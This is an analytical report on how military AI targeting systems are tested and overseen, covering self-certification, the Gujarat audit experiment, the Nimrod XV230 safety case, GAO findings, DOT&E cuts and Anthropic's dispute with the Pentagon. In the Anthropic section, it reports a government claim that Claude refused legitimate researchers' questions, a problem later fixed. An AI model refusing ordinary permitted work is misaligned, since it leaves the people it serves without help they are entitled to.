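An independent tester may choose harder cases than a developer who wants the system to pass, but 300 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, whoever runs them. Like developers, independent testers cannot foresee all of the enemy's tricks, and an update to the system can make their reports obsolete.

Actual use supplies the cases that testing lacks. At 342 targets a day, a system would accumulate 30,000 cases in about 88 days, though someone would still have to determine whether it was right in each one. Approval before use therefore cannot replace later review, however capable the tester. Approval is still worth requiring just to keep out a system that fails in the first few hundred trials, because every case after approval may be a strike on real people.

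## Self-certification by developers and operators

Outsiders rarely see the raw results of military tests and usually have to rely on self-certification. There are four kinds of self-certification, each given by people who know different things.

### Four kinds of self-certification

| Kind | Who gives it | What they know that outsiders do not |
|---|---|---|
| Test claim | The vendor that developed the system | Training data, failed tests, discarded versions and known weaknesses |
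| Approval | The programme office that buys it | Full test reports, dropped requirements and pressure from deadlines |
| Self-assessment | The command that uses it | Actual working habits, near misses, complaints and refused recommendations |
| Promise about use | Whoever controls the system or sets terms for it | Planned operations and how officials interpret the rules |

A vendor knows how many tests it ran, and that number can change what a result means. Suppose a detector is wrong 5% of the time and the vendor tries it on ten separate sets of 100 images. The detector has about a 72% chance of making no more than two mistakes on at least one set. The vendor could then truthfully advertise a test with an error rate of 2% or less. Anyone who saw all ten results would estimate a rate much closer to 5%.

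A programme office knows what compromises it made. But if it dropped urban trials to meet a deadline, its approval may look the same as one for a fully tested system.

The command knows things that the developer and the buyer may never learn, such as how quickly staff click through recommendations at the end of a shift. Admiral Cooper's statement that humans would always make the final decisions in the Iran campaign was a self-assessment. His staff, unlike outsiders, could find out how long those humans spent on each target.

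A promise about use concerns future conduct, so no test can confirm it in advance.

### The argument against relying on it

The case against self-certification has three premises:

1. The certifier gains from a favourable result.
2. The certifier tests the system against the assumptions it used to build it.
3. Outsiders cannot tell a careful certificate from a careless one.

If all three hold, outsiders should not accept a certificate as proof that a system is sound. The certificate may still be accurate, since a company with strong reasons to exaggerate can also make a good product.

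Military users, however, have a lot to lose from a bad system, which seems to count against the first premise. Patriot crews shot down their own side's aircraft in 2003, and a command that fears doing the same may test software more harshly than any outsider would. But this incentive is weaker when an error mainly harms the other side, as when a detector labels a school as a barracks, than when it endangers the command's own troops, as when a detector misses a missile launcher. Law, conscience, public anger and the cost of wasted missiles give a command reasons to avoid mistaking a school for a barracks, but its own survival seldom depends on avoiding that error. The official who approves the system is also often not the person who will use it in combat.

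### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Measuring how far a certifier's interest distorts its reports requires checking the facts separately. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did this for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

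The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new arrangement with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
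- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings had been.

Towards the end, the same agencies also made unannounced checks at a random sample of plants under the old arrangement. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. The figure was 23 percentage points lower under the new arrangement. Plants whose auditors reported more truthfully also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

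Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully on plants it was assigned than on plants that hired it. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

This is strong evidence for the first premise, because the researchers assigned plants at random, independently measured the true values and tracked the effect on pollution itself. The experiment can't show which part of the new arrangement mattered most, since all the parts were introduced together, although Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

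Part of the false reporting came from low audit fees, which may not be a problem in military testing. Plants under the old arrangement paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements. The experiment also studied only outside auditors. A developer's own testers depend on the developer even more than a hired auditor does, which suggests they would be more biased.

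Random checks can deter false reports even when they are fairly rare. If each reading has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies five readings has a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked, and the chance rises to 89% for ten. Copying the method for a targeting system would be harder, because an inspector can measure a chimney again two weeks later, while a building may be rubble by then. The method suits stored recommendations better, as long as someone can still establish what was at each location.

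Many of the false readings in Gujarat were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. Outsiders could look for the same pattern in military certificates. If the limit were a 5% error rate and many certificates reported 4.8% or 4.9%, outsiders would have reason to investigate. But this check would need a published limit, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't set one.

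### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Developers usually know their system better than anyone else, which is the best reply to the second premise. They can find faults that an outsider with a manual and a few weeks wouldn't think to look for. But they may overlook a mistake they have built into the test. A team that assumes the target database is correct might score its software against that database. If the database listed a school as a barracks, the software would then be marked correct for identifying it as one.

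The RAF's Nimrod XV230 is a case of this from before machine learning. The reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry. In the executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and that a hot duct had ignited it.

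The Ministry of Defence already had a "safety case" for the Nimrod that should have identified this danger. British rules required a safety case for military aircraft, which had to identify, assess and reduce any hazard that could cause a catastrophe. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's own Nimrod team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

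Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Staff collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways it was unsafe.

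BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and did not tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's team then rated the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

The 30-year record could prove little because the aircraft's design had changed during that time. Manufacturers fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had flown with all three for only about 12 years. In a later speech, the UK Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the RAF had also started using its ageing Nimrods more heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. People were relying on a record from an earlier version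 of the aircraft under easier conditions, and the same risk arises with software that developers keep updating.

A similar duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress. A team looking for danger might have reopened the question. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been taken as a warning.

One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, and people remember this one because its safety case failed so badly. Haddon-Cave blamed rushed work, budget cuts and BAE's concealment of unfinished tasks, as well as the assumption that the aircraft was safe. But the disaster is evidence against the idea that a developer's knowledge is enough. BAE had the best access to the design records, yet it missed a hazard that earlier manufacturers had built into the aircraft, and everyone who was supposed to check its work also assumed the aircraft was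 safe.

After the review, the government created the Military Aviation Authority to provide independent regulation and assurance, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's buying arm. Haddon-Cave welcomed this and other changes in *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, along with the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

### Careful and careless certificates

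A certificate is informative only if the certifier would have refused to certify an unsound system. Suppose 70% of the systems developers submit are sound, and a certifier passes all the sound ones. The value of its certificate then depends on how many unsound systems it also passes.

| Share of unsound systems that the certifier passes | Chance that a certified system is sound |
|---|---|
| All of them | 70% |
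| Half | 82% |
| One in ten | 96% |

The certificate may be worded identically in all three rows. If a certifier passes every system, outsiders learn nothing new from its approval, however detailed its documents are. To tell the rows apart, they would need to know how many systems the certifier had rejected and how the approved ones performed later.

Defenders of self-certification can argue that vendors have commercial reasons to be honest. A vendor that lies about its product may lose future sales, and a buyer can write penalties into the contract. Both are real incentives, especially when the buyer can see the failure for itself, as officers would if their map software crashed twice a day.

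But both incentives work only if somebody discovers the false claim. Gujarat's rules already allowed severe penalties. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, cancel that auditor's reports on other plants and close a plant that broke the rules. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting, because the regulator seldom had reliable evidence against an auditor. Concern for reputation may even have encouraged false reports, since plants could shop around for a lenient auditor.

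Penalties had more effect once the information improved. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest punishments for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. Contract penalties could discipline a weapons vendor in the same way if an independent party checked its claims.

The Defense Department has not made full use of its contracting experience. In an earlier review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO asked whether they collected lessons from their purchases, such as useful contract terms on testing or data rights. Officials at the department and three other agencies said they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require it. If one programme office discovers that a vendor's test claims were misleading, the next office to buy from that vendor may never find out.

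Secrecy makes reputation weaker still. A vendor's other customers cannot avoid a product because of failures they are not allowed to know about.

### The US audit office's survey

In its October 2026 report on responsible AI, GAO questioned the people who run military AI projects, which outside bodies rarely do. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2021 it adopted six "tenets" for putting them into practice, including governance, testing and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. The central AI office provides guidance, but the department's components, such as the military services and defence agencies, do most of the work. GAO notes that the department's 2023 AI strategy tells them to proceed according to "self-assessed maturity levels".

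GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components about one AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the projects as weapons and tools for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. The table combines the components' answers with GAO's department-wide figures, which Military Times reported.

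| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Planned efforts still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

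Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. The officials might not have planned for monitoring yet, which may explain part of their uncertainty about it. But a team that leaves monitoring until later may find that the system doesn't store the necessary data.

The risks identified by six of the officials' teams should not count against their projects, since every weapon carries risks and a good team looks for them. The other four officials' projects are potentially more worrying, because their teams may have found no risks either because there were few to find or because nobody had looked.

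The survey answers are also self-reported. Officials have little reason to invent shortcomings, so their admissions are more credible than their assurances. The actual situation may therefore be worse than the table shows. An official may also have misunderstood a question or lacked the information to answer it.

The sample was also small. The department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and GAO selected ten for its survey. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide share of about 12% to 74%.

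Projects that ignored the tenets had not necessarily broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were in a memo rather than a binding department instruction, although people understood that they should follow them.

The staffing figures come from the department as a whole, not from ten people's answers to a questionnaire. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the seven vacant posts during a reorganisation. The working council where components discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the same small division organises it. Four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

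The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out.

None of these figures measures how often a system is wrong. A project's detector could be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the project followed all six tenets. The figures do suggest that the department would struggle to tell accurate detectors from inaccurate ones, because it has few specialists to ask and some of its officials cannot say whether anyone will keep monitoring the systems.

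### Britain's responsible-AI officers

The British system also leaves most oversight to individual organisations, but each has a named senior person responsible for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 bodies, from the Army to the nuclear weapons establishment, that have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers set up processes, arrange training and make sure that staff can pass serious concerns upwards. Each submits an annual statement on how their organisation follows the ministry's AI policies, backed by "auditable evidence".

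A named officer with an annual deadline is easier to hold responsible than a council that can stop meeting. But the officers do not develop, test or certify systems, so their statements are about management. An officer could honestly confirm that every project had completed a risk assessment without knowing how often any of the systems made mistakes.

Haddon-Cave had criticised the same habit in aviation. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he complained that audits tended to examine how people had produced a safety case, not whether it was any good.

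The evidence behind the statements is useful to outsiders only if someone outside the organisation examines it. The ministry's report does not describe any outside examination of the officers' statements, although the ministry does take outside advice. Its ethics panel, which includes academics and members of civil society, has met ten times since 2021.

The ministry acknowledges that its work on responsible AI is "formative" and that every officer's statement identified the shortage of qualified staff as a major challenge. It concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but readers cannot test this because the report does not state how many AI systems the ministry has, how many had problems or whether any officer declined to give an assurance.

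GAO's report is more useful to an outsider because it gives figures, including some that embarrass the department. The ministry wrote the British account itself, in terms such as "most" and "several", so there is much less to compare. This does not mean that British practice is worse than American practice.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

A promise about how people will use a system is especially hard to check when the use is secret. Anthropic objected to military use of Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

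When negotiations broke down, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He did so on 3 March 2026 under two separate laws, barring the company's products from the department's contracts, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Two courts then reached different results:

- On 27 August, a federal court in California rejected the designation under a law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
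- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of the three judges held that this law covers risks from any person, hostile or not. The third thought that it also required malicious intent.

Anthropic has challenged the second ruling. A spokesperson for the department told MeriTalk that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

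The court case over whether the government could exclude Anthropic gives some indication of whether the company could check what the military did with Claude, though the courts were not deciding that question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the deployed model.

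A company without access to its model on a classified network cannot read the requests or logs there. It would know what it had trained the model to refuse, but it would depend on the customer, a leak or a news report to find out how people were using it. According to Steptoe, Anthropic told the department that a potential operation would violate its terms of use, so it knew about at least one plan. But being able to object to a plan that comes up in discussion does not show that a company could detect one that officials kept from it.

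Training a model to refuse certain requests does not require access to the deployed system, because the limit is built into the model. But this works only if the model can identify a request as one it should refuse. A request to rank twenty vehicles by distance may look the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or straight to an armed drone. The vendor would also not learn of a refusal unless someone reported it.

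Refusals also carry risks. The government presented evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved, and argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The appeals court found this concern reasonable. Commanders need to know beforehand what a system will refuse to do, and a vendor could help by testing and documenting the system's refusals before deployment.

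The department's promise to limit Claude to lawful uses is no easier to verify, because its own lawyers would decide what is lawful and the evidence of what its staff did would be on the same classified networks. Even a vendor with full access would be a doubtful overseer, because it could lose the contract by reporting a violation.

Fewer vendors may now ask for limits of this kind. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 strategy states that responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Mondaq reports that the appeals court attributed Anthropic's exclusion to its refusal to accept a contract term. A company that wants the department's business has good reason to accept the same term. If it does, the public can rely only on the department's own account of how it uses the model.

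## What makes an overseer independent

The alternative to trusting the department's own account of its AI is to have someone independent check it. The word "independent" guarantees little by itself, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser that signed off the work without reading the reports. Five questions make independence easier to check:

- Who appoints the overseer, and who can remove it?
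- Who pays for its work?
- Who chooses what it examines?
- Who controls its evidence?
- Who can hold back its report?

An official who can dismiss an overseer can punish it for an unwelcome report, and one who controls its budget can reduce the number of future reports. Control over what the overseer examines is harder to notice, because an honest report on a well-run payroll system looks like oversight even though it contains nothing about targeting. The Minab investigation was less independent because the department under investigation decided when to publish.

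Whoever controls the evidence can distort a result even if the overseer makes no mistakes. Suppose a command holds 1,000 targeting files, 50 of which contain an error, and is allowed to withhold 100 on security grounds. If 40 of the faulty files are among the 100 withheld, the overseer will find 10 errors in 900 files and report an error rate of 1.1% instead of the true 5%.

Overseers are also independent only of particular people. The Pentagon's inspector general is independent of CENTCOM, which has no say over who holds the job, but not of the president, who does.

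### Seven overseers compared

The table applies the five questions to American bodies. It gives the formal rules, which may not match what happens in practice.

| Overseer | Who appoints and removes it | Who pays | Who chooses the subject | Where its evidence comes from | Who can hold back its report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal legal adviser | The armed forces | The department | The commander, by asking for advice | The planning staff | The commander |
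| Responsible-AI office | The department | The department | The department | Mostly the project teams | The department |
| Departmental test office (DOT&E) | The president, with Senate consent to the appointment | The department, from money Congress approves | The law for the largest programmes; the director or defence secretary for others | Tests that the military services run | The department can restrict the public version, but Congress receives the report |
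| Inspector general | The president, with Senate consent to the appointment | Congress, through the defence budget | The inspector general, though the defence secretary can stop some inquiries | Its own interviews, records and subpoenas | The department can classify parts |
| National audit office (GAO) | The president appoints its head from outside the department; Congress controls removal | Congress | Mostly Congress | Its own interviews and a legal right to records | The department can classify parts |
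| Legislative committee | Voters and party leaders | Congress | The committee's majority | Hearings, requests and subpoenas | The majority; the department can classify parts |
| Outside contractor | The client | The client | The client | Mostly the client | Usually the client |

GAO comes closest to passing all five tests, but it can still depend on what officials tell it, as it did in its survey of ten AI projects. The defence secretary cannot punish a congressional committee, but the committee's majority may not want to embarrass a president of the same party.

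Oversight bodies pass some tests and fail others because they exist for different purposes. A legal adviser has to work inside the headquarters to know about a strike before it happens. The adviser fails most of the tests, which does not make them bad at the job but does mean their approval should not count as an audit. A contractor can be independent of one party and dependent on another. If the test office hires analysts to examine a missile, the manufacturer has no power over them, but the department can still end their contract.

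The inspector general can choose what to investigate, but the defence secretary can stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it. Congress must then be told. This exception matters for targeting because an audit of a system like Maven would probably need both the plans and the intelligence.

### The US weapons-testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress attribute the decision to malfunctioning M16 rifles and the failed Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) instead mentions the Bradley armoured vehicle, which was far into development before it had a full test programme.

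The military services run most of the tests themselves. Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) from 2018 to 2021, said the office makes sure that the services design and carry out each test correctly and draw conclusions that the data support. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing examines whether a weapon would be useful in combat, beyond whether it meets its technical specifications. The law requires DOT&E to oversee such testing for every programme above certain cost thresholds, and its director or the defence secretary can add others. The director reports to both the secretary and Congress.

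On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted this as a cut from about 94 people to 46, though the new total could be 45 if the 30 civilians include the executive. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) also gave the earlier staff as 94.

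Hegseth also gave officials seven days to end the work of between 100 and 200 contractors. He put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties. This put an official from one of the services in charge of judging the services' tests, and the Senate had not confirmed him for the job, though he may have done it impartially.

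#### The reasons for the cuts

The department gave duplication, cost and speed as its reasons. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to the order. The department also wanted to give the services and combatant commands "greater trust".

The duplication argument has some support outside the administration. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He called its work valuable but burdensome. Zacharias accepted that it did many tasks that are not in any statute, such as promoting new testing methods.

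But an independent check is meant to duplicate some work. The inspectors in Gujarat discovered false pollution readings by repeating the auditors' measurements. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Biden, argued that program managers and the people who built a weapon may not admit that its tests were poor. He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had the influence to get faults fixed, whereas Congress and the press pay attention to DOT&E's annual report.

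The reorganisation was expected to save more than $300 million a year, a large share of the office's budget, of which it had spent about $389 million so far in fiscal 2025. It may not save money overall, because one fault found late can require an expensive redesign. According to the letter to Hegseth, the department had not provided an analysis to justify the reorganisation by May 2026.

Speed is the most serious of the three reasons. In a video about the cuts, Hegseth said he wanted "warfighters [to] get what they need faster", in DefenseScoop's words. That November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times (2026). The reasoning is that troops are also in danger while they wait for a better weapon. This is true, but a fault that testers miss is still there when the weapon reaches the troops. Faster fielding lowers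 the total risk only if the benefit of having the weapon early exceeds the harm from the extra faults, and the department has published no estimate of either.

#### What the audit office found

Congress asked GAO to review the effects of the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that they limited the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight.

GAO counted authorised civilian posts, so its figures differ from staff counts. The office had 126 posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterwards, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. In GAO's breakdown, the cyber unit was back to nine of its former ten posts, while the land warfare unit had five of 19. The office also lost a directorate whose work included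 emerging technologies.

The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The drop overstates the effect of the cuts, because the office removed some programmes that had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. For others, it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. It dropped the Army's future assault aircraft, meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters, according to the *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing* from Senator Warren's office.

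Even with a shorter list of programmes, each person had more to do. The number of programmes per civilian rose from 2.5 before the order to 3.8 with 45 posts, or more if any of those posts were vacant. This is a crude measure because not every civilian assesses weapons, but staff also told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some in fields they did not know. They reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare.

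The office's coverage was already too narrow before the cuts. The "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases, falls outside its formal mandate. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times. Staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests. The office could miss an AI targeting tool bought this way, or one that costs less than the threshold for mandatory oversight.

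The order also disrupted the office's access to its evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, held the department's raw test data under contract. When work on that contract stopped, the office's staff had trouble getting the data for about two months, even though their legal right to see it had not changed.

Much of GAO's evidence about workload came from staff who had just watched colleagues lose their jobs, which may have influenced what they said. However, GAO's figures for posts and programmes do not depend on opinion, and they support the staff's accounts. GAO identified a greater risk of hidden faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one.

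Hegseth weakened the office through its budget, staff and contracts, without any change to its legal status. A statute that guarantees an overseer's independence therefore does little without adequate funding. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the director to fulfil the job's legal duties, but the department still judges how much is enough.

GAO found that the rank of the office's deputy directors had also contributed to how seriously the services took the office. The deputies had been senior executives, with roughly the standing of a two-star general. Their replacements were more junior staff who kept their existing duties.

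By 31 July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the letter from members of Congress. They called this an apparent attempt to avoid disclosure and asked for the reports to be restored. The passage of law they quoted requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, which is different from posting it online. Congress can publish the reports it receives, but researchers who want to know which weapons failed their tests now depend on it to do so.

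### The dismissal of the inspector general

President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, in January 2025, along with inspectors general at more than a dozen other agencies. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken this law, but did not reinstate anyone.

Finding a successor took nearly a year, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. The article, by an employee of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, says the successor's actions and earlier ties to the administration have raised doubts about his political independence.

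The office nevertheless published its critical evaluation of the civilian-harm programme in May 2026. It had chosen the subject itself, and it rejected the under secretary's claim that the department was already complying with the law. So an office can still criticise its department after losing its inspector general, probably because career staff do most of the work.

The case is less reassuring than it looks, though, because the office began that evaluation at the end of 2024, before the dismissal. The new leadership let an existing inquiry finish, but that does not show it would start a similar one. If inspectors now avoid subjects that might get them fired, outsiders cannot count the reports that go unwritten. A better test would be whether the office opens its own inquiry into how forces used Maven in Iran.

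### A regulator inside the ministry

Britain responded to the Nimrod disaster by creating the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority sets safety rules for military flying, checks whether units and suppliers follow them, and certifies aircraft designs. It has been part of the Defence Safety Authority since 2015. Both are inside the Ministry of Defence, and serving officers work there alongside civilians.

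This arrangement separates the regulator from the teams that buy and fly the aircraft, as the Nimrod safety case did not. A regulator with its own engineers can disagree with those teams, and it doesn't have to meet their deadlines. It also has an advantage over DOT&E because it makes binding rules and stays involved for as long as an aircraft is in service, whereas DOT&E mainly oversees tests and reports on the results.

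By the five tests, however, the authority is independent of squadrons and project teams but not of the ministry. The ministry funds it, and its officers may want good postings elsewhere in the armed forces later. Ministers could shrink it much as Hegseth shrank DOT&E. The director of DOT&E at least has a post that Congress created and a duty to report to Congress.

Whether this is independent enough depends on who suffers when the regulator is wrong. If it passes a dangerous aircraft, British crews may die, and their families, the coroner and the press will demand an explanation. The ministry therefore has its own strong reasons to want a strict regulator. If a similar body passed a targeting system that mistook schools for barracks, the victims would usually be foreigners with little access to British courts or newspapers. The ministry would then have less reason to want a strict regulator,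 since a candid one could do it more harm than a lenient one.

An internal regulator on the British model would therefore be a good way to catch AI faults that endanger a country's own forces, such as a drone that flies into friendly helicopters. For errors that mainly harm other people, someone outside the ministry would need to check the regulator's work and have the power to publish the findings. The regulator's rules would also have to cover software that never leaves the ground, such as a program that produces target lists, which an aviation regulator has no obvious reason to examine.

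### Checks from outside the state

Every overseer in the table belongs to or works for the country whose forces it examines, but the United Nations mission that investigated Minab did not. The United States could not dismiss its members, choose its subject or delay its report, so the mission passed three of the five tests. Its funding is harder to judge, because the United States is a major contributor to the UN budget. The mission failed the test on evidence because it did not control the American records, where the evidence about Maven would be.

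Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that states check one another's military AI systems. They write that current AI commitments focus on self-verification, and that military systems need "rigorous multi-party verification processes". States would first agree on which parts of a system inspectors could see, such as its code, training data, logs or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability and how to measure it.

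Fujimoto and Benz draw on a precedent from nuclear arms control. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, without learning much else about them. Fujimoto and Benz concede that there is no comparable test for AI. AI systems are also easier to change than missiles, since an operator could load new weights an hour after the inspectors left.

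Other treaties are less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one state to demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification. Fujimoto and Benz blame this on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the difficulty of separating peaceful from military work. All three problems apply to AI, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that research is urgent, but these problems are also a reason to expect little from verification soon.

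In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". A majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

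Neither account mentions any decision on outside checks. The preparatory draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have each state review its own weapons and investigate incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". States could voluntarily exchange information about their reviews, subject to security and commercial secrecy. The experts agreed on a final version in September 2026. Austria complained at a UN preparatory meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves how to control such weapons. The final version is unlikely to have added outside inspectors, since these governments accepted it.

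Even a strict version would leave out much of the software now in use. The December draft covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it would not cover Maven. For decision-support systems, independent oversight will have to come from national bodies for the foreseeable future.

### What distance costs

The main objection to independent overseers is that they know less than insiders and slow everything down, and both complaints are partly true. An auditor who has never worked in a targeting cell may not realise that analysts routinely ignore a certain warning. LaPlante said that experts in testing complex weapons are "people you can’t just grab off the street", and the need for them grows as weapons include more AI. Secrecy makes the shortage worse, because auditors of classified systems need clearances and secure rooms. DOT&E lost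 some of its secure workspace in the reorganisation.

Being close to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it, though, as BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod showed. An overseer can also acquire knowledge without giving up independence, by hiring former operators or paying a research institute for advice. It should not leave its only copy of the data, or all of its expertise, with a contractor whom the audited department can dismiss within a week. GAO asked Congress whether the department needs its own test data repository. That would solve the problem with the contractor, but the department would control the repository, so an auditor would still want a separate copy.

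How much time oversight adds depends on when the overseer gets involved. Testers who first see a weapon when it is finished can only approve it or delay it. If they join at the start, they can plan their tests while the developers are still building, and faults are cheaper to fix. An earlier GAO review, cited in the letter to Hegseth, found that the department's policies for its main acquisition routes largely failed to reflect this practice. Some of the delay that officials blame on independent testing may therefore come from bringing testers in late.

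Testers who are involved early may be reluctant to fail a system they helped to shape. One remedy is to have some testers advise the developers and others, who had no part in the design, judge the result. This requires more staff, which is difficult for an office with five people to cover land warfare.

A lawyer from outside the headquarters often couldn't review an individual strike in time, so the commander's own lawyers and analysts have to do that work and independent review has to come after the strike.

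## What an auditor must be able to see and understand

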